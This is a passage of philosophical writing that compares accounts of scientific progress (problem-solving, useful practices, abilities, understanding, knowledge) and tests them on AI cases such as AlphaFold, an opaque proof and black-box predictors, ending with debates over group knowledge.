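Medieval physicians believed that bloodletting cured most diseases and had theories about why it worked. Dellsén points out that these theories were progress on Laudan's account, because the research traditions of the day treated the question as a real problem and the theories as solutions. Laudan accepted this, but Norton, Dellsén and colleagues, in *Medical Progress*, think it is reason enough to reject his account, at least for medicine. Bird made a similar objection using the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's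 blood could split diamonds. On Laudan's account, a theory of how the blood does this could count as progress, even though the blood doesn't split diamonds.

Bird also argued that if we measure progress by counting solved problems, we can mistake a scientific revolution for regress. Suppose a community uses a false theory to solve more and more problems, then switches to a true theory that has solved only a few so far. By Laudan's count, the switch is a step backwards. Kuhn insisted that a revolution must end in progress, but he also recognised that a new paradigm may lose some of the old one's solutions.

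Counting solved problems looks more sensible in an AI version of this case. Suppose someone discovered the true theory of how proteins fold, but biologists could apply it only to a few small proteins. They would be foolish to replace AlphaFold with the theory, because they would lose a great many solutions. But they could keep both, and the theory would still be a major discovery, even though it would barely increase the number of solved problems.

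The bloodletting objection doesn't apply directly to AlphaFold, because researchers can compare its predicted shapes with measured ones. But a neural network trained on medieval medical records might learn to predict very accurately which patients a physician would declare cured by bloodletting. In the physicians' tradition, this would be an impressive solution to a real problem. Modern networks often learn from labels that people supply, so their trainers can likewise get a solution to exactly the problem they posed and learn nothing about the disease they wanted to study.

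### Useful ways of working

Shan (2022), in *The Functional Approach*, agrees that Kuhn's and Laudan's versions face serious problems, but thinks philosophers abandoned the general approach too quickly. In Imre Lakatos's alternative version, a research programme progresses if it keeps predicting new facts with some success. AlphaFold predicts facts that nobody knew. But Lakatos also wanted the programme's theory to develop ahead of the evidence, and nobody can identify a theory that develops when a network makes more predictions.

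In Shan's version, science progresses when people propose more useful exemplary practices. An exemplary practice is a particular way of defining and solving problems, which typically includes concepts, experiments and patterns of reasoning. It is useful if other people can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and finding new ones in different fields.

Shan's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas in the 1860s. Mendel followed pairs of contrasting traits from one generation to the next, classified the traits as dominant or recessive, and counted how often each appeared. In 1868 Darwin proposed that cells throw off tiny particles, called gemmules, that parents pass on to their offspring, but there was no reliable way to test this. In 1900 Carl Correns reported repeating Mendel's procedure successfully, and Hugo de Vries reported that it worked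 for other plants, including poppies.

Biologists mostly ignored Mendel's paper for more than thirty years. Kuhn and Laudan held that a community always knows whether it is progressing. That view makes it hard to explain how biologists could have missed Mendel's progress for so long. Shan answers that a practice can be useful before people recognise its usefulness.

Shan's account favours AlphaFold over the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Any laboratory can run AlphaFold, and its predictions raise new questions in fields such as drug design. So far nobody has found a method in the proof's 17 million lines for solving other problems. But people can repeat the general procedure, in which an AI system searches for a proof and a computer checks it. Shan could therefore count the procedure as progress but not the proof. This seems odd, because the proof is what answered the mathematicians' question.

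Dellsén makes a similar complaint, using Newtonian mechanics as an example. During the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, scientists used it to understand one phenomenon after another. Each application seems to have been progress, even though the practice was not new. Similarly, once biologists have AlphaFold, its next prediction involves no new practice. On Shan's account, it would therefore not be progress, even if it gave the protein shape that biologists most wanted to know.

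Dellsén also thinks that Shan's account counts too much as progress, and returns to the example of bloodletting. Medieval medicine offered an ambitious framework for defining and solving all sorts of problems, and Shan does not require the theories in such a framework to be true or even close to the truth.

Shan replies to the general complaint that the account leaves out truth and knowledge. A good way of solving problems is itself a kind of knowledge, knowledge of how to do something. We can also say that it leads to truths if we adopt Michela Massimi's view that what makes a scientific claim true depends partly on the scientific perspective from which people make it, though people with other perspectives must still be able to assess the claim. Mendelian hypotheses were true by the standards of the Mendelian approach, and later geneticists could test them in new ways.

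Dellsén replies that this doesn't help with bloodletting. Even if the physicians' theories were true in their context, they are false in ours. They should therefore not count as progress in our context, but on Shan's account they do.

Shan could give a better answer by emphasising that a useful practice must provide a *reliable* framework. If biologists could fail to see that Mendel's practice was useful, physicians could also believe that a practice was useful when it wasn't. They wrongly thought bloodletting was a reliable way to treat most diseases. On this reading, bloodletting was never useful in Shan's sense, except for a few conditions that it does relieve, such as an excess of iron in the body. Usefulness would then depend on what actually happens to patients, which would make it harder for Shan to stay neutral about the nature of truth. But this answer would also distinguish AlphaFold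 from the network trained on medieval records, which any account of progress should be able to do.

### What space scientists value in AI

The philosopher Heather Douglas suggests, more simply, that science progresses when people become better able to predict, control and intervene in the world. Shan objects that this leaves out some theoretical work. De Vries spent two decades revising Darwin's theory of heredity, and correctly placed the hereditary material in the nuclei of cells, but it isn't clear that this made anyone better at controlling heredity.

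Stuart and Winters also define progress in terms of what scientists can do, but they started by asking scientists about AI. Winters interviewed 25 people in space research: eight project managers, seven permanent researchers, four postdoctoral researchers and six graduate students. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and were semi-structured, so Winters could follow up on whatever the participants brought up. Winters then labelled passages in the transcripts by topic, grouped the labels into themes, and went back to five of the participants with further questions.

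Most participants talked about specific problems that AI could help them solve. One manager, who looks for uses of AI in space exploration, described a consultant who gave a very technical pitch about knowledge graphs and neural networks without understanding what the missions needed. The manager asked what problem the algorithms would solve and said that a good spreadsheet is enough for some problems.

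Another manager's team developed a system that detects early signs of an eye condition affecting astronauts on long missions. It analyses pictures of the retina taken with a phone camera, and the team trained it on data from patients on Earth. The system has flown to space once, and it worked.

Other participants valued AI for extending their abilities more generally. One postdoctoral researcher was working on systems that continue to learn after deployment. Such learning could help a probe on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, because nobody knows the surface conditions well enough to train the probe for them in advance.

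Stuart and Winters were surprised that the participants hardly mentioned truth, knowledge or understanding, and did not bring up the opacity of AI systems. Stuart and Winters think this is because scientists can check the results in other ways. If an AI system suggests a lighter design for a component, for example, engineers can weigh and test it. (A later section discusses whether such checks make opacity harmless.) Stuart and Winters also cite an interview with scientists at Google DeepMind, who took a demand for explainability as a sign that the model wasn't working well enough yet.

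### The ability account

From these interviews, Stuart and Winters developed the view that science progresses when scientific abilities improve. Scientists may gain a new ability, or an existing one may become more precise or reliable. An ability can belong to a person, a group, or people together with their instruments.

Stuart and Winters call solving one problem or finishing one project a success, and reserve "progress" for the more general gain in what scientists can do. Not all of these gains involve solving problems. For example, a probe that can explore unfamiliar terrain might be valuable even if nobody has a particular problem for it to solve.

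The ability account handles bloodletting better than Laudan's. Medieval physicians thought they could cure most diseases by bloodletting, but they couldn't. Stuart and Winters accept that scientists can be mistaken about their own abilities. They can also explain how scientists with a false theory make progress. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Joseph Priestley tried to remove phlogiston from air, and in doing so gave chemists the ability to make oxygen.

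AlphaFold is clearly progress on this account, because biologists can now find protein shapes that they could not find before. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is again a less clear case. It may show that mathematicians working with AI can prove much harder theorems than before, but that ability would have improved just as much if they had used it on a theorem that nobody cared about. How much the proof itself adds depends on what mathematicians can now do with it.

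It also matters whether people have an ability themselves or only with AI. With Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, people can make vaccines that nobody could make before. But they may have become worse at research, in which case losing the oracle would leave them worse off than when they started. One researcher Winters interviewed similarly worried that AI can enhance the imagination of people who have already developed it but dull that of people who haven't.

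Stuart and Winters do not settle whether an ability like this belongs to the machine, its operators, or the whole team. They also do not explain how to weigh conflicting abilities against each other. They require only that at least one relevant ability improve, so by their definition the oracle's arrival would be progress even if people lost many of their own skills.

### How much the interviews show

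The participants were not a broad sample of scientists. Twenty of the 25 worked for one large space organisation, and eleven of those were on the same team. Winters had been a guest at one of the organisations and recruited participants through existing contacts. Space research also depends heavily on technology. For example, a rover stuck in the shade during the two-week lunar night is lost, regardless of what anyone has learned from it. Stuart and Winters do not claim that all scientists talk this way, but they think their findings might extend to fields such as fusion research, robotics and much of medicine.

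Stuart and Winters also did not ask the participants what scientific progress is because, they explain, people tend to answer such questions with mottos that don't reflect what they do. That is a good reason, but not asking makes the participants' silence about truth and understanding hard to interpret. A carpenter asked about a new saw will probably talk about how well it cuts, not why people need houses. Stuart and Winters acknowledge that scientists may also have learned to talk about problems and capabilities because funders want to hear about them.

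Some participants seemed to want more than abilities. An astronomer who studies the remains of planets around dead stars said it was "incredibly rewarding" to understand how things work and fit together. The astronomer was talking about astronomy rather than AI, which is some evidence that the interview topic affected what people mentioned.

Another participant had hoped to use AI to work out how dark matter is distributed near the centre of our galaxy. The results were disappointing because telling the possible distributions apart would have required much better observations. Stuart and Winters interpret this as a failure to gain a useful ability. But the participant wanted the ability in order to find out what dark matter is, so the example fits the knowledge account at least as well.

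### Are abilities only a means to progress?

Critics can accept that abilities matter a great deal and still deny that improving them is itself progress. Norton and colleagues hold that better methods promote progress, because their scientific purpose is to lead to later advances. A critic could say the same of better abilities.

Stuart and Winters answer that this doesn't fit their interviews, in which improving abilities seemed to be progress in itself. But people can value something highly as a means to something else, so we can't tell from the participants' enthusiasm for new abilities whether they valued those abilities for their own sake.

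Stuart and Winters also answer that if abilities are good only because they lead to truth, knowledge or understanding, we can ask what those are good for. They suspect that philosophers find it strange to value abilities for their own sake mainly because philosophers are used to valuing other things. They add that some philosophers, such as Hasok Chang, consider knowledge itself a kind of ability.

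This makes the accounts more evenly matched, but it doesn't show that abilities are valuable in themselves. Suppose engineers build the most precise telescope in history, and a storm destroys it before anyone uses it. On the ability account, astronomy progressed when the telescope was built, then lost that progress when it was destroyed. If abilities only promote progress, the telescope could have led to progress but never did. The second description seems more natural.

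The astronauts' eye test is a better case for the ability account, because the test is worth having even if nobody learns anything new about the condition from it. But Norton and colleagues distinguish progress in medical science from progress in medical practice, and a critic could say that the eye test is progress only in practice. The critic would then have to say the same about a vaccine from the oracle, even if it saved many lives.

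Stuart and Winters also suggest that the understanding account might be a version of their own. Dellsén has elsewhere named three hallmarks of understanding, and two of them are the abilities to predict a phenomenon and to explain it. If Stuart and Winters are right, the two accounts may disagree mainly about which abilities matter. AlphaFold has made biologists far better at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it has not by itself enabled them to explain why proteins fold as they do.

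## Progress as greater understanding

Dellsén's account holds that progress consists in understanding, which he connects with prediction as well as explanation. It therefore leaves more room for black boxes than its name suggests. If understanding were only a matter of explanation, a result that nobody understands would presumably contribute nothing until someone worked out why it holds, and this would probably be the hardest of the five accounts for such a result to satisfy.

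In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding*, Dellsén (2016) held that science progresses when, and only when, scientists come to grasp correct ways of explaining or predicting more of the world. He has since changed the account in two ways. Understanding is now the state of mind that normally lies behind the ability to explain and predict, not the ability itself. And scientists no longer have to be in that state themselves. As Dellsén now puts it, research must make information public that enables relevant members of society to understand a phenomenon better. (A later section discusses who they are.)

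### What a phenomenon depends on

The restated account relies on dependency models, which usually represent causal dependence but can also represent other kinds. For example, a spring's stiffness depends on its material and number of coils, but it would be odd to say that the coils cause the stiffness. On Dellsén's definition, people understand a phenomenon if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, and they understand it better the more accurate and comprehensive the model is.

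One of his examples is the pendulum. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens discovered that the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back is approximately

T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. A pendulum 1 metre long takes about 2.0 seconds. Doubling the time requires four times the length, so a 4-metre pendulum takes about 4.0 seconds.

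The formula's omissions are also informative. It has no term for the mass of the weight, so a heavier weight makes no difference. It also has no term for the width of the swing, which hardly matters as long as the swing is small. Dellsén counts learning that something is irrelevant as understanding because it rules explanations out, even though it doesn't explain anything itself. He also counts grasping a phenomenon's effects as part of understanding it. The explanation of a car crash might mention bald tyres and an icy road, but someone who understands the crash well also knows how it injured the driver.

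*Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021) uses an object attached to a spring to illustrate the difference between accuracy and comprehensiveness. Suppose the object weighs half a kilogram, the spring has a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, and we pull the object 10 centimetres along a table and let go. A model that ignores friction predicts that the object will start to move back with an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. If the table is slightly rough, friction might cut that to about 2, so adding friction makes the model more accurate. Adding facts about what determines the spring's stiffness makes the model more comprehensive, even if everything in it was already correct.

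### A law and a black box

Suppose one person knows Huygens's law and another has a sealed box. Given a pendulum's length, mass and location, the box always displays the correct time for one swing. Its owner tries it on four pendulums.

| Length | Mass | Location | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 kg | Earth | 2.0 s |
| 1 m | 5 kg | Earth | 2.0 s |
| 4 m | 1 kg | Earth | 4.0 s |
| 1 m | 1 kg | Moon | 4.9 s |

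Both people can predict the period of any pendulum. But the person with the law also knows how the period changes with length and that weight doesn't affect it, while the owner of the box has only four numbers.

She could learn more by choosing her questions well. The first two rows suggest that mass is irrelevant, and a few dozen more would probably reveal the square root. So a black box can help its owner build a dependency model. This is easy with three inputs, but it could be hopeless with a network that takes thousands of inputs whose effects depend on one another.

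Reliable predictions can also mislead people about what a phenomenon depends on. Suppose someone trains a network on the clocks in a shop, where all the longer pendulums have heavier weights. The network might correctly predict how long each pendulum takes to swing from its weight alone. If the owner then puts a heavier weight on one pendulum without changing its length, the network will wrongly predict that it will swing more slowly. Anyone who had relied on the network to learn how pendulums work would think the time depends on weight, when it actually depends on length.

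### Understanding without knowledge

Dellsén argues against the knowledge account with examples in which people gain understanding without knowledge, or knowledge without understanding. His main example of understanding without knowledge is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein started from the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, and showed that molecules should jostle small particles enough to move them visibly under a microscope. He thought this might be the motion that botanists had reported, but wrote that his information was too imprecise to judge. Many physicists still doubted the kinetic theory. Dellsén therefore argues that Einstein did not know that the theory was true or that the motion it explained was real, and that his paper did not supply this knowledge. Yet the paper was clearly a great advance,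 because it correctly showed what the motion depends on.

Supporters of the knowledge account could reply that Einstein did learn something, namely that the kinetic theory would explain the motion if the theory were true and the motion real. Dellsén answers with the example of Oresme, who believed that goat's blood could split diamonds. Suppose Oresme had a false theory that implied this. He would then have known that his theory would explain the splitting if the theory were true and the splitting real, and Bird denies that this would be progress. So Bird must apparently either accept that Oresme would have made progress or deny that Einstein did.

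Bird has ways out. He already holds that some knowledge matters more than other knowledge, so he could say that it matters much more what a true theory would explain than what a false one would, even if nobody can yet tell which is which. He would then have to give Oresme a tiny amount of credit. Or he could say that Einstein's paper only promoted progress in 1905, by telling experimenters what to measure, and that the progress came a few years later when Jean Perrin's measurements convinced most of the doubters. This sounds harsh, but Dellsén is just as harsh about Robert Brown, who discovered the motion in 1827. He says that Brown merely observed it, which conveyed no understanding and so was not yet progress. (In fact Brown also tried powdered glass and rock, and their particles moved too. He had therefore shown that the motion doesn't depend on the particles being alive, which is understanding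 by Dellsén's own definition.)

Dellsén's later example is the theory that chromosomes carry inherited traits, which Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed between 1902 and 1904. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann had each proposed a carrier that turned out not to exist. Dellsén argues that these three failures gave biologists reason to distrust a fourth theory, however good the direct evidence for it was, so in 1905 they did not know that it was true. He thinks the theory was still progress as soon as it was public. One could reply that three failures are a weak reason to dismiss good evidence. But if he is right, scientists can make progress before their evidence is strong enough for them to know that a theory is true.

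This makes the understanding account more lenient than the knowledge account about some AI results. Suppose an AI system publishes a correct and readable account of what causes a disease, but with too little evidence to justify believing it. This counts as progress on Dellsén's account but not yet on Bird's. But if the system published a thousand rival accounts and only one was right, nobody would know which one to use, and the public would probably be no better able to understand the disease. Dellsén similarly says that people would rarely use an accurate model without evidence to tell it apart from the inaccurate ones.

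### Knowledge without understanding

Dellsén gives examples of knowledge that adds no understanding, such as the correlation between storks and births around Berlin. Another is the outcome of an experiment that scientists already know to be random. They learn the outcome each time they run it, but this doesn't help them explain anything or predict the next outcome. In a third example, untrained observers spend a long time carefully recording the date and time of every gull sighting around New York City, but not where they were or how many of them were looking. Their list is useless, even though they know that every entry is true.

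Dellsén concludes that knowledge without understanding is not progress. But the facts in his examples are all trivial, so we can't tell whether the problem is that they add no understanding or that they are unimportant. A better test would be an important fact that adds no understanding, but such facts are hard to find. If Heidari and Mohseni's oracle supplies a working vaccine, people learn that catching the disease depends partly on vaccination. Psychiatrists who know that lithium steadies patients' moods have a similarly sparse model of what mood depends on. By Dellsén's definition, both are small gains in understanding, even though nobody knows the mechanism.

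Dellsén also counts some bare discoveries as progress. When Europeans came across the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs, they learned that mammals' fur and milk did not evolve in the same step as live birth. He considers this progress because it is information about what mammals' traits depend on, even though the platypus itself was still a puzzle.

A proof that nobody can follow is a better test, because it can establish a theorem without showing what the theorem depends on. Even then, the theorem may help people understand something else. For example, the positions of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis determine how closely the prime numbers keep to their average spacing. Learning that the hypothesis is true would therefore improve a mathematician's model of the primes, at least if they had not already assumed it.

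### Explaining old facts with old theories

Scientists often use a theory they already accept to explain a fact they already know. Dellsén's example is Isaac Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion. An object on a spring is a simpler example. Hooke's law says that the spring's force is proportional to how far we stretch it, and Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration. Together they imply that the object's acceleration is a = −kx/m, where k is the spring's stiffness, x is the distance stretched and m is the object's mass. (The minus sign means that the spring pulls the object back.) Scientists who already accepted both laws add no new content by accepting this equation, because it follows from them. Dellsén therefore argues that their theories have not come any closer to the truth. But they now see what the acceleration depends on, and he thinks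 that is clearly progress.

Niiniluoto's reply to Rowbottom, that an unknown consequence can be a new question, covers some of these cases, but less obviously those in which scientists already accepted both the theory and the fact, and only the connection between them is new. To cover those, he would have to treat "does this theory explain this fact?" as a question in its own right. The knowledge account covers them more easily, since scientists come to know that the theory explains the fact.

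Dellsén also argues that understanding depends on how people state a theory. If two theories have exactly the same content but one is much simpler to work with, scientists prefer the simpler one. He thinks the knowledge account can't explain this preference, because knowing either theory amounts to knowing just as much. On his account, the simpler theory is better because people can explain and predict more with it. The same could be said of two proofs of one theorem, one ten pages long and the other 17 million lines, since only the shorter proof is likely to show a reader why the theorem is true.

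Dellsén goes further and counts some falsehoods as progress. The standard derivation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide, though they do. Physicists can derive the law without this assumption. He thinks they keep the false version because it makes it clear that the collisions don't matter.

### Barometers and opaque networks

A barometer measures air pressure, which tends to fall before a storm. Dellsén holds that someone who can predict storms from a range of barometer readings partly understands the weather, even if she can't explain it. One correct forecast wouldn't be enough. He later argues that using a barometer commits her to thinking either that a chain of dependence connects the readings with the storms or that something else explains both. If she believed neither, she would have no reason to look at the barometer.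 Dellsén concludes that becoming able to predict something reliably "inevitably" increases one's understanding of it.

The same argument applies to an opaque network that forecasts storms from satellite data. Someone who trusts the network because of its record must think that something in the data is connected with storms. She therefore has an accurate dependency model, though it contains almost nothing. It may not be enough for us to say outright that she understands storms. But Dellsén's definition of progress requires only an increase in accuracy or comprehensiveness, so the network should count as a little progress.

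How much predictive success adds to understanding depends on what people already believed. The first people to use a barometer may have learned from its success that storms and air pressure are connected. But biologists were confident long before AlphaFold that a protein's amino acid sequence largely determines its shape, so the network gave them the shapes of individual proteins without teaching them that connection. If we count the whole collection of predictions as a dependency model, like an enormous version of the pendulum table, it is very comprehensive, but no biologist could hold it in mind. If we don't count it, people's ability to predict can improve enormously while their model of what depends on what barely changes, so "inevitably" is too strong.

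So a lot depends on what it means to *grasp* a model. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, and Michael Strevens has suggested that the question may be the deepest in all philosophy. Dellsén's 2016 paper uses a working definition from Stephen Grimm, in which grasping includes being able to anticipate how some parts of a system would behave if others were different. This excludes a student who has memorised the steps of an explanation without following them.

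The owner of a barometer may understand little about its readings. If she carries it up a mountain, the reading will fall because there is less air above her. If she knows only that low readings go with storms, she will expect a storm, but someone who knows that the barometer measures air pressure will not.

But the owner of the pendulum box also meets Grimm's definition. She can tell us that a swing would take 3.5 seconds if the pendulum were 3 metres long, because she can type in the length and read the answer. If that counts as anticipating, she grasps just as much as the person with the law. To deny this, we have to say that the ability must belong to her alone, not to her and the box together. But we can't rule out every aid, because physicists who solve their equations on a computer still understand what they are doing. They can often tell roughly what the answer should be before the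 computer finishes, and recognise some answers as mistakes. The owner of the box can't do either unless she has worked out the pattern for herself.

Grasping a model might then mean having it in mind in a form one can reason from. "Storms depend on whatever the network is picking up" is a belief about dependence, but very little follows from it. If only beliefs we can reason from count, someone who uses an opaque network may understand no more than before. But the barometer owner's belief that there is some connection or other gives him hardly more to reason from. Dellsén could deny that the network's user understands anything new, but he would probably have to say the same about the barometer owner.

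### Intelligible theories and limited minds

Henk de Regt has a stricter view, which *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart 2025) compares with several others. For de Regt, understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory, one whose qualities make it easier for a particular scientist to use. His best-known test is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Huygens's law passes easily, since anyone who knows it can see that lengthening a pendulum slows the clock. The sealed box fails because its owner has to run it to find out anything.

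The test depends on scientists' skills, so a theory that is unintelligible today might become intelligible with practice. But people can become familiar with a predictor without understanding what it predicts. After ten years with the same opaque network, a weather forecaster might be able to anticipate its predictions, but she would still lack the explanation of the weather that de Regt requires.

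Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, connects understanding more directly with the limits of human minds. The world is causally complex, and people can only cope with simple patterns in it. We understand a phenomenon when we grasp a causal pattern that it fits and that bears on what we want to know. Potochnik thinks grasping a pattern includes appreciating its scope, the conditions under which it holds. The barometer owner on the mountain lacks this appreciation, as does anyone who can't tell when a network's predictions will stop being reliable.

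The pattern we need depends on our question. Potochnik describes a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. One pattern explains why the pressure in the can rises with its temperature, and another explains why a closed car gets so hot in sunlight. A perfect simulation of every molecule in the car would reproduce both patterns, but someone reading the output might not find either.

Potochnik concludes that the ultimate epistemic aim of science is understanding, not truth, and that understanding takes priority when the two conflict. This is a strong reason to deny that an accurate but incomprehensible theory achieves the aim of science. In *Science and the Public*, Potochnik says that understanding is both a state of mind and an achievement, so feeling that one understands is not enough. For example, a person who feels enlightened by an AI system's fluent but false explanation has not gained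 understanding.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, thinks we undervalue simple patterns if we say they matter only because human minds are limited, which would imply that a more powerful mind might not need them. Elgin discusses a model of how water drips from a tap, which Potochnik had also used. The model treats the water as a vertical line and ignores gravity as the drop is about to break off. Nobody can solve the full equations for the drop. Elgin argues that even if someone did, the solution would not let us see that gravity is irrelevant at that point, or that drops of other liquids take the same shape, because too much detail hides the pattern.

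This argument is convincing for a single calculation. A sufficiently powerful calculator could also solve the equations without gravity, do the same for a hundred liquids, and compare the results. It would find the pattern without treating the water as a line, much as the owner of the pendulum box could discover that mass is irrelevant. So perhaps not every mind needs simplified models. But every mind would need the comparisons, and an AI system that only supplied the full solution for each drop would have left them out.

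### Understanding as skill

Stuart defends another kind of understanding, closer to the ability account. People have pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for gaining those skills. The second condition separates skills from mere abilities. Good eyesight lets someone see everything on an X-ray, but finding the tumour is a skill that radiologists have to learn. Stuart thinks current AI systems are not responsible for what they can do, so they have abilities without understanding. But scientists who learn to use these systems can gain understanding. Their skill is primarily with the tool, and indirectly with whatever they use it to study. Stuart says any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding.

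On this view opacity isn't a barrier to understanding, since a person can become skilled with a tool without knowing how it works inside. Effort matters more, so a researcher who spends months learning where a network fails, and how to combine its predictions with experiments, gains more understanding than one who types in a question and copies the answer. This seems right, but it strangely implies that if engineers make the network so easy to use that nobody needs any skill, scientists will get the same results with less pragmatic understanding. It also implies that the oracle might provide almost no understanding of this kind.

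Stuart also argues that other kinds of understanding often require pragmatic understanding, because grasping an explanation is itself a skill. A physicist who grasps Einstein's equations can use them to work out something new, such as that black holes should exist. If so, pragmatic understanding is part of what Dellsén's account requires. But skill with a network is a poor substitute for skill in reasoning about storms or proteins, and a scientist could be very good at using the network with very little skill in that reasoning.

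### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

The best reply for defenders of the knowledge account is that all genuine understanding is knowledge, which is Bird's view according to Dellsén. To understand why something happened is to know what causes, processes or laws brought it about. If so, whenever science gains understanding it also gains knowledge, and Dellsén has only drawn attention to an especially valuable kind. Bird grants that, other things being equal, knowledge that is also understanding is more significant than knowledge that isn't. He agrees, for example, that researchers who counted and classified the billions of grains of sand on a stretch of beach would add little to progress, because they would add to knowledge but little to understanding.

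Dellsén replies that this definition doesn't help with Einstein, who did not know what caused Brownian motion. If understanding requires knowledge, Einstein's paper provided neither, and Bird still can't count it as progress. Dellsén adds that the word "understanding" is unimportant, since readers who think understanding requires justification can take him to mean a similar state that doesn't require it.

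Dellsén also argues that knowing the cause isn't enough for understanding. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that a flagpole's height, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the pole's shadow. You now know what the shadow's length depends on, but if you can't follow the geometry, you can't say how the shadow would change as the sun sinks. Dellsén would say that you don't understand the shadow's length even partially.

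Bird could answer that you don't know enough yet. Someone who has mastered the geometry knows how long the shadow would be with the sun at any height and how to work out new cases, and grasping may be nothing more than having this further knowledge. But the owner of the pendulum box could also know any particular answer by asking for it, so Bird would have to explain why knowing the law is different. The obvious explanation is that someone who knows the law knows how the answers are related, which the owner of the box may not know.

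Dellsén argues for understanding from an old puzzle about the value of knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. This makes it hard to say why knowledge is better than true belief, and Dellsén cites philosophers who think understanding raises no such difficulty. An infallible black box makes that claim less certain. Its owner also gets to Larissa every time, though she might want to understand the route so that she could find her way if the box broke, or recognise a better road. If these are the only reasons, understanding is valuable because of what people can do with it, and its value is no less puzzling than that of knowledge. Dellsén has to hold that seeing how things depend on one another is valuable even to a traveller whose box will never break.

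## Whose knowledge or understanding counts

Philosophers who say that progress consists in knowledge or understanding often leave open who has to know or understand. Suppose an AI system grasped how proteins fold, in whatever sense Dellsén's understanding account requires, and no person did. On that account, this could be a great advance or no advance at all, depending on whether the system's understanding counts.

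In *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?*, Dellsén argues that every account of scientific progress has to settle whose knowledge or understanding counts. One theory can replace another only if someone accepts it. On Laudan's account, something is a problem only relative to assumptions that someone holds. Knowledge and abilities have to belong to someone. Even Popper, who insisted that scientists shouldn't believe the theories they propose, distinguished the theories they have provisionally accepted from those they haven't. Dellsén thinks the question is unavoidable because cognitive progress is improvement in what someone represents, knows or can do.

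Most philosophers have assumed that it is scientists who must know or understand a result for it to count as progress. This could mean most individual scientists in a field, or the field as a group. Bird prefers the group view, and his theory of group knowledge requires surprisingly little of individuals.

### A discovery that everyone has forgotten

Bird imagines a Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a peer-reviewed journal. A few years later Dr N. has died, and the few others who read the paper, including the editor and referees, have died or forgotten it. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows what Dr N. discovered, because anyone who needs the result can look it up. He contrasts this with a Dr Q., who makes a discovery but dies with the results stored away and unpublished. As Povich explains in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, what individuals have in mind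 can be exactly the same in both cases, yet Bird thinks the community knows only Dr N.'s discovery.

Bird reaches this view by asking what knowledge does for a person, then looking for something that does the same for a group. He gives three conditions, none of which refers to what any individual believes. The group must produce claims that can be true or false, have mechanisms that make those claims more likely to be true, and use them as a basis for action or further inquiry. Science meets these conditions because journals publish claims, referees filter them and other scientists build on them.

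Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend a similar view with a simpler example. A thousand people want to know, between them, the first million digits of pi. Each memorises a different stretch of 1,000 digits, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the right order. No member knows, or could know, all million digits, but Hiller and Randall think the society does. They also think it would lose this knowledge if someone destroyed the sheet, even before anyone noticed. But every digit is in somebody's head, which makes this case easier to accept than Dr N.'s.

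Most theorists of group belief set a stricter standard than Bird does. Dellsén points out that on the leading accounts, a group believes something only if its members have committed to treating it as the group's view, as members of a university department do when they vote. Scientists seldom vote on one another's findings, and the living scientists in Dr N.'s field have never heard of the discovery.

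### Lackey's objections

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example of the creationist biology teacher, objects that if you know something, it is reasonable for you to act on it, but a group can act only through its members. Suppose regulators approve a drug that is safe only if Dr N.'s discovery is true, and none of them has heard of it. Even if the drug turns out to be safe, they were lucky, and approving it wasn't reasonable. Lackey concludes that the community did not know what Dr N. had discovered.

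Povich answers that the discovery did not cause the decision, which merely happened to fit it. A person can also know something but act in line with it for unrelated reasons, and we don't conclude that the person lacks the knowledge. To test Lackey's claim, we need a case in which the published result affects the decision although nobody is aware of the result. Povich imagines an automated system that searches old papers for statistically sound results, finds Dr N.'s paper and passes the result to another system, which recommends developing a drug. A scientist who has never heard of the discovery clicks "approve". Povich thinks the community has acted reasonably on what it knows, and Bird expects such cases to become more common as scientific work is divided up and automated.

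In Lackey's own automated case, the 47 members of a United Nations commission each enter population data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this result to a newspaper, but no member of the commission is aware of it. Lackey doubts that the commission has acted, any more than an automatic door acts when it opens. She adds that the members would vote against more funding for programmes involving Latinos, because the computer's result would give them no reason to vote for it. Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could resolve in advance to vote for the funding if the computer finds a rise, and have an intern press the button without seeing the figures.

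In this version, the commission's arrangements must contain some information that no person has. People arguably know everything they need to, since they know that the computer is reliable and what to do if it reports a rise. But if the birth rate had been falling, they would have known the same things and the vote would have gone the other way. Lackey can still refuse to call this knowledge, since she requires at least some of the members responsible for a group's view to hold the justified belief themselves. She could add that nobody would notice an absurd figure, because nobody looks at it.

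Lackey also asks what happens if scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. discovered, teach it in lectures and approve drugs because of it. She thinks this belief would undermine any knowledge the community had. Povich replies that Dr N.'s paper might undermine the belief instead, because the paper is correct and easy to find, and compares looking it up to searching one's memory. This comparison may help Lackey more than Povich. If a man sincerely denies something he learned at school and could recall with effort, we would hesitate to say that he knows it. It seems more natural to say that he is in a position to know it, which is how Lackey describes the community in Dr N.'s case.

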